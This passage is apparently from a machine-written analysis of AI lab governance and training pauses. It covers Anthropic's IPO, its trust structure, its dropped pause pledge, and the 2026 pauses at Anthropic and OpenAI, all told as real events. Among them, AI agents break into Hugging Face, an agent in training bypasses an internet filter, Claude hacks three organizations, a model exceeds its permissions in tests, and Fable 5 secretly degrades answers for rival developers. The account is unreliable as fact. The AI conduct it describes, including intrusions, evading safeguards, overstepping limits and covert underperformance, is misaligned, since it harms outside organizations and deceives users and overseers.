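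| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of the board's seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

These votes do not cover training schedules. Managers set the schedules, the board can overrule the managers, and the trust can replace most of the board. The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit notes, but it can elect directors who would.

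The founders decide by majority how to cast their special share's votes, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore decide the election of the remaining directors and any proposal from ordinary shareholders, including a proposal to stop delaying models. Each founder owned between 241 and 246 million Class A shares at the end of September, worth more than $20 billion at the sale price. They have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each would still have about $4 billion that depends on the company's success.

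The directors' legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit mostly gives them permission to slow down. Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon business opportunities, which makes it hard for a shareholder to claim later that a delay came as a surprise. The duty is much less effective at forcing a delay, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

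The trust is also largely untested. Its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026. Under Anthropic's revised safety policy, the trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval. However, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that these powers concern models that already exist. To stop the next model, the trustees would probably have to replace directors and hope the staff accepted the decision, whereas OpenAI's staff did not accept their board's decision in 2023.

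Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies that one shareholder controls.

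Ordinary shareholders have little power at the main competitors either:

- **SpaceX**, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June. It raised $75 billion at a value of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Elon Musk controls it alone, without an equivalent of Anthropic's trust.
- **Alphabet**, Google's parent, is an ordinary corporation with no public benefit duty. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have about half the votes.
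- **OpenAI** submitted confidential paperwork for a share sale in June but said a sale might be a while away. It remains under the control of its nonprofit foundation.

Public shareholders therefore cannot use their votes to make any of these companies go faster. They can still sell their shares, which can lower the share price and reduce the wealth of everyone who owns shares, including the people who make the decisions.

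### How public money changes the incentive

Investors reprice a listed company every trading day, while a private company gets a new valuation every few months, when it raises money. A listed company also reports its results every quarter, so a delayed model can quickly lead to disappointing quarterly results. Investors in Anthropic have paid for very fast growth. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a June calculation by PitchBook, a financial data company, that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its valuation, which was then $965 billion.

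Disclosure lets anyone read who controls Anthropic and which risks it admits to, and in time it will include audited accounts. But accounts show how much a company spent on computing, not whether it trained a model carefully. SaferAI, an organization that grades AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Investors kept raising the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars, so either they had not noticed the grade or they did not think it would affect profits.

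A listing changes employees' incentives. While they still have to hold their shares, seeing the price every day gives them a reason to want the next model soon. Once they can sell, they can put the money elsewhere and will lose less if a competitor wins, which lowers their enmity in the race model. They can also afford to resign. An employee who had already sold would have risked much less than Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused to promise not to criticize OpenAI.

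A share sale helps a company that wants to slow down mainly by raising money it never has to repay. Buyers who dislike a delay can sell their shares to someone else, but Anthropic keeps the $117.6 billion. Before the sale, it had to persuade new investors every few months that it was still growing. The sale made a short delay easier to survive, but Anthropic will eventually need new investors again, and Axios expected some investors to pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit duty (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

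### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic first promised to pause training under some conditions. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required protections. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company was about to train a model more dangerous than its protections could handle. It also reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers did not match them. Amodei hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would later make such rules binding, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

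The commitments became looser over time. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level before it had a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without having fully defined the fourth, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

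On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over Claude, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a safety roadmap that it described as ambitious but not binding. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would take the lead. The Oxford research organization GovAI largely agreed, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. But it worried that companies that had copied the original policy might now make the same change.

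Kaplan's argument is sound for a company whose lead is shorter than the pause it would need. But the leading companies are rarely far apart, so the argument would conveniently excuse almost every company from almost every pause. Public shareholders had nothing to do with the change, since Anthropic was still private. Private investors, who put $30 billion into the company that same month, may have mattered more.

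Also in February, Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, which cost it a $200 million contract. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers saw the refusal and trusted the company more for it, whereas nobody outside could see a decision about training. That difference would explain why Anthropic gave up the pledge and kept the limits, although its leaders may have thought the limits did more good.

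In June, Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. Three days later, it called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the company to a car with a gas pedal but no brake. He presumably meant that the industry as a whole lacks a brake, because any single company could decide not to start a training run.

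*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours. The order came three days after Fable's release and followed a report that users could get around the models' safeguards. It did not prevent Anthropic from training its next model.

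### OpenAI stops some of its training

OpenAI paused some of its work after the discovery in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Greg Brockman, its president, said it paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. On August 18 the company announced that it had also stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error.

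A larger pause followed in September. An agent in a training run had bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and had sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On September 28 the press reported that OpenAI would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns.

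Anthropic had similar problems. On July 30, it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organizations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. A month later it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier reinforcement learning.

| Pause in 2026 | Trigger | Scope | Length | Could outsiders check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models near release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until August 28 | Mainly from OpenAI's statements |
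| Anthropic, August | Followed Claude's intrusions | Outside cyber tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Mainly from Anthropic's statements |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past an internet filter | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | No end date announced | Mainly from OpenAI's statements |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its permissions in tests | Public release | Indefinite | Yes for the release, no for use inside OpenAI |
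| Anthropic, November | No specific incident | First training stage of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Partly, if evaluators inside the company see the training |
| Anthropic, November | Safety work needs to keep up | General release of new advanced models | No end date reported | Yes for releases |

In every case but Anthropic's November pauses, something had already gone wrong. A company has strong commercial reasons to pause after an intrusion, because another intrusion could bring lawsuits, lost customers or a government order. These pauses show that companies can halt expensive work when they are alarmed, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would halt when its tests had only suggested a danger.

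### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on September 12 that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had thought the 2023 pause letter premature. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reports that Amodei compared studying the dangers of models from that period to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

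Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the work of building its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* reports that he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to make models safer. He asked for outside evaluators with access like an employee's, common standards among companies in democracies, and cooperation between countries, but he did not propose to stop training.

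The request for evaluators addresses the weakness shown in the last column of the table. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with access to training records could tell a competitor whether a pause had happened.

Sam Altman replied two days later that "pacing" did not mean "stopping" either. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said older safety policies had concentrated on finished models and companies now needed rules for development. OpenAI had started writing a safety case, an argument that the work will be safe, before each reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so a policy that applied only at release would have come too late.

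Both companies kept releasing advanced models during the autumn, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

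### The announcements of November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it. He announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

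Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. That rule could stay in force after January, and it slows the feedback loop that worries Amodei most, in which each model helps build the next. But two weeks will be enough only if testers can find a serious fault that quickly, and GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous abilities.

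Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first. He would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wanted a law requiring government agencies, or testers they license, to examine models, including those a company uses only internally. The law would also block training or release when a model's safeguards were too weak for its abilities. It would give the government the power to enforce much of what Anthropic had dropped from its own policy in February.

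OpenAI published its own essay the same day. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said these limits could rise as safety methods improved. They also wanted developers to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes their statement that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". They complained that OpenAI had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

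OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests for the thresholds. It promised to publish its own progress on this measure, although competitors would find the figures useful, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). If a company claimed to be slowing down while its perplexity improved as fast as ever, there would be reason to question the claim. The figures will be hard to compare, though, unless companies test their models on the same text and someone else checks the results. A model can also become more dangerous through better tools or later training while its perplexity hardly changes.

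### What a six-week delay could cost

Suppose Anthropic's run rate starts at $100 billion and grows by $10 billion a month, and all of that growth depends on new models. The growth figure is an assumption, not the company's forecast. A six-week delay would push the growth back by a month and a half, so the run rate after six months would be $145 billion instead of $160 billion.

At every date after the delay, the annual run rate is $15 billion lower than it would have been. This means a loss of $1.25 billion in revenue a month, or $15 billion over the first full year. The monthly loss is two-fifths of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic has agreed to pay to SpaceXAI alone.

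The true loss from a delay of this kind would probably be smaller, for several reasons:

- Existing models keep attracting customers, so part of the growth would happen anyway.
- Pretraining comes months before a release. The company may be able to make up some of the time in later stages, especially if the staff it moved to safety have already solved problems that would have held up the release.
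- If the company is short of computing power, it can use the chips that would have trained the new model to serve customers.
- Lost revenue is more than lost profit, because serving fewer customers saves some costs.

The figure is therefore an upper bound on the revenue lost to the delay, provided that growth resumes at the same rate and existing customers stay. The loss could be larger if a competitor released a much better model during those six weeks and permanently took customers. Amodei's description of the race suggests this is possible. He said American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, a quarter of a six-month lead and an eighth of a twelve-month lead.

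Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, so investors did not appear to mind. If the company was worth about $1.3 trillion beforehand, the rise added roughly $200 billion to its value. Amodei's own shares gained about $3.6 billion, before any gift to charity. A single day's price is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had fallen about a third from its first-day peak in less than two weeks, and the rise may have had other causes. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that any public company's share price will immediately fall if it slows down.

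The claim that companies cannot stop is therefore too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted important work, and Anthropic did so without an emergency. But neither stopped developing AI altogether, and no company has yet accepted a delay of many months while its competitors carried on. The $117.6 billion from Anthropic's share sales would cover a shortfall of $1.25 billion a month for almost eight years if the company had no other use for the money, but it has already promised its suppliers several times that amount.

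### Whether new rules would protect the leaders

Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. The accusation implies that a company calling for slower progress and stricter rules just after raising more money than almost anyone else is trying to keep newcomers out.

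The critics can point to the cost of compliance. According to The Decoder, a framework proposed by Anthropic would require developers of the most capable models to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. If this cost an illustrative $100 million a year, it would equal less than 0.1% of what Anthropic raised in November, but 5% of the $2 billion that Mira Murati's Thinking Machines raised in 2025. A coordinated slowdown could also preserve the companies' current ranking, and competition law normally forbids, for good reason, agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

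Anthropic has tried to hinder competitors before. When it released Fable 5 in June, it disclosed in the documentation that the model would secretly give worse answers if it judged that someone was using it to develop a rival frontier model. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, researchers found the passage within hours. About a day later, Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible, but did not remove it.

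The companies reply that their proposals would apply first to themselves. As Lawfare points out, Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should exempt smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. Anthropic's framework does this with thresholds, and it would also assign evaluators so that a rich company could not choose a lenient one. OpenAI adds in its essay that common standards would keep a careful company from losing ground to a careless one. Careful companies do face this problem in the race model, and even a company with no wish to exclude anyone would want it solved.

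Only some of the proposed rules would help the leading companies. Reporting and evaluation cost roughly the same for every company above the threshold, so they burden a newcomer that has just crossed it the most. A rule that blocks training once a model reaches a certain capability would stop the leader first and give its competitors time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for a rule like that, unless it expected the government never to enforce it.

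Anthropic's delay is some evidence of its sincerity, because the company slowed down before any law required its competitors to do the same. The evidence would be stronger if the delay had been expensive, but on the day Amodei announced it, Anthropic gained far more in market value than the example above suggests it could lose in revenue over several years.
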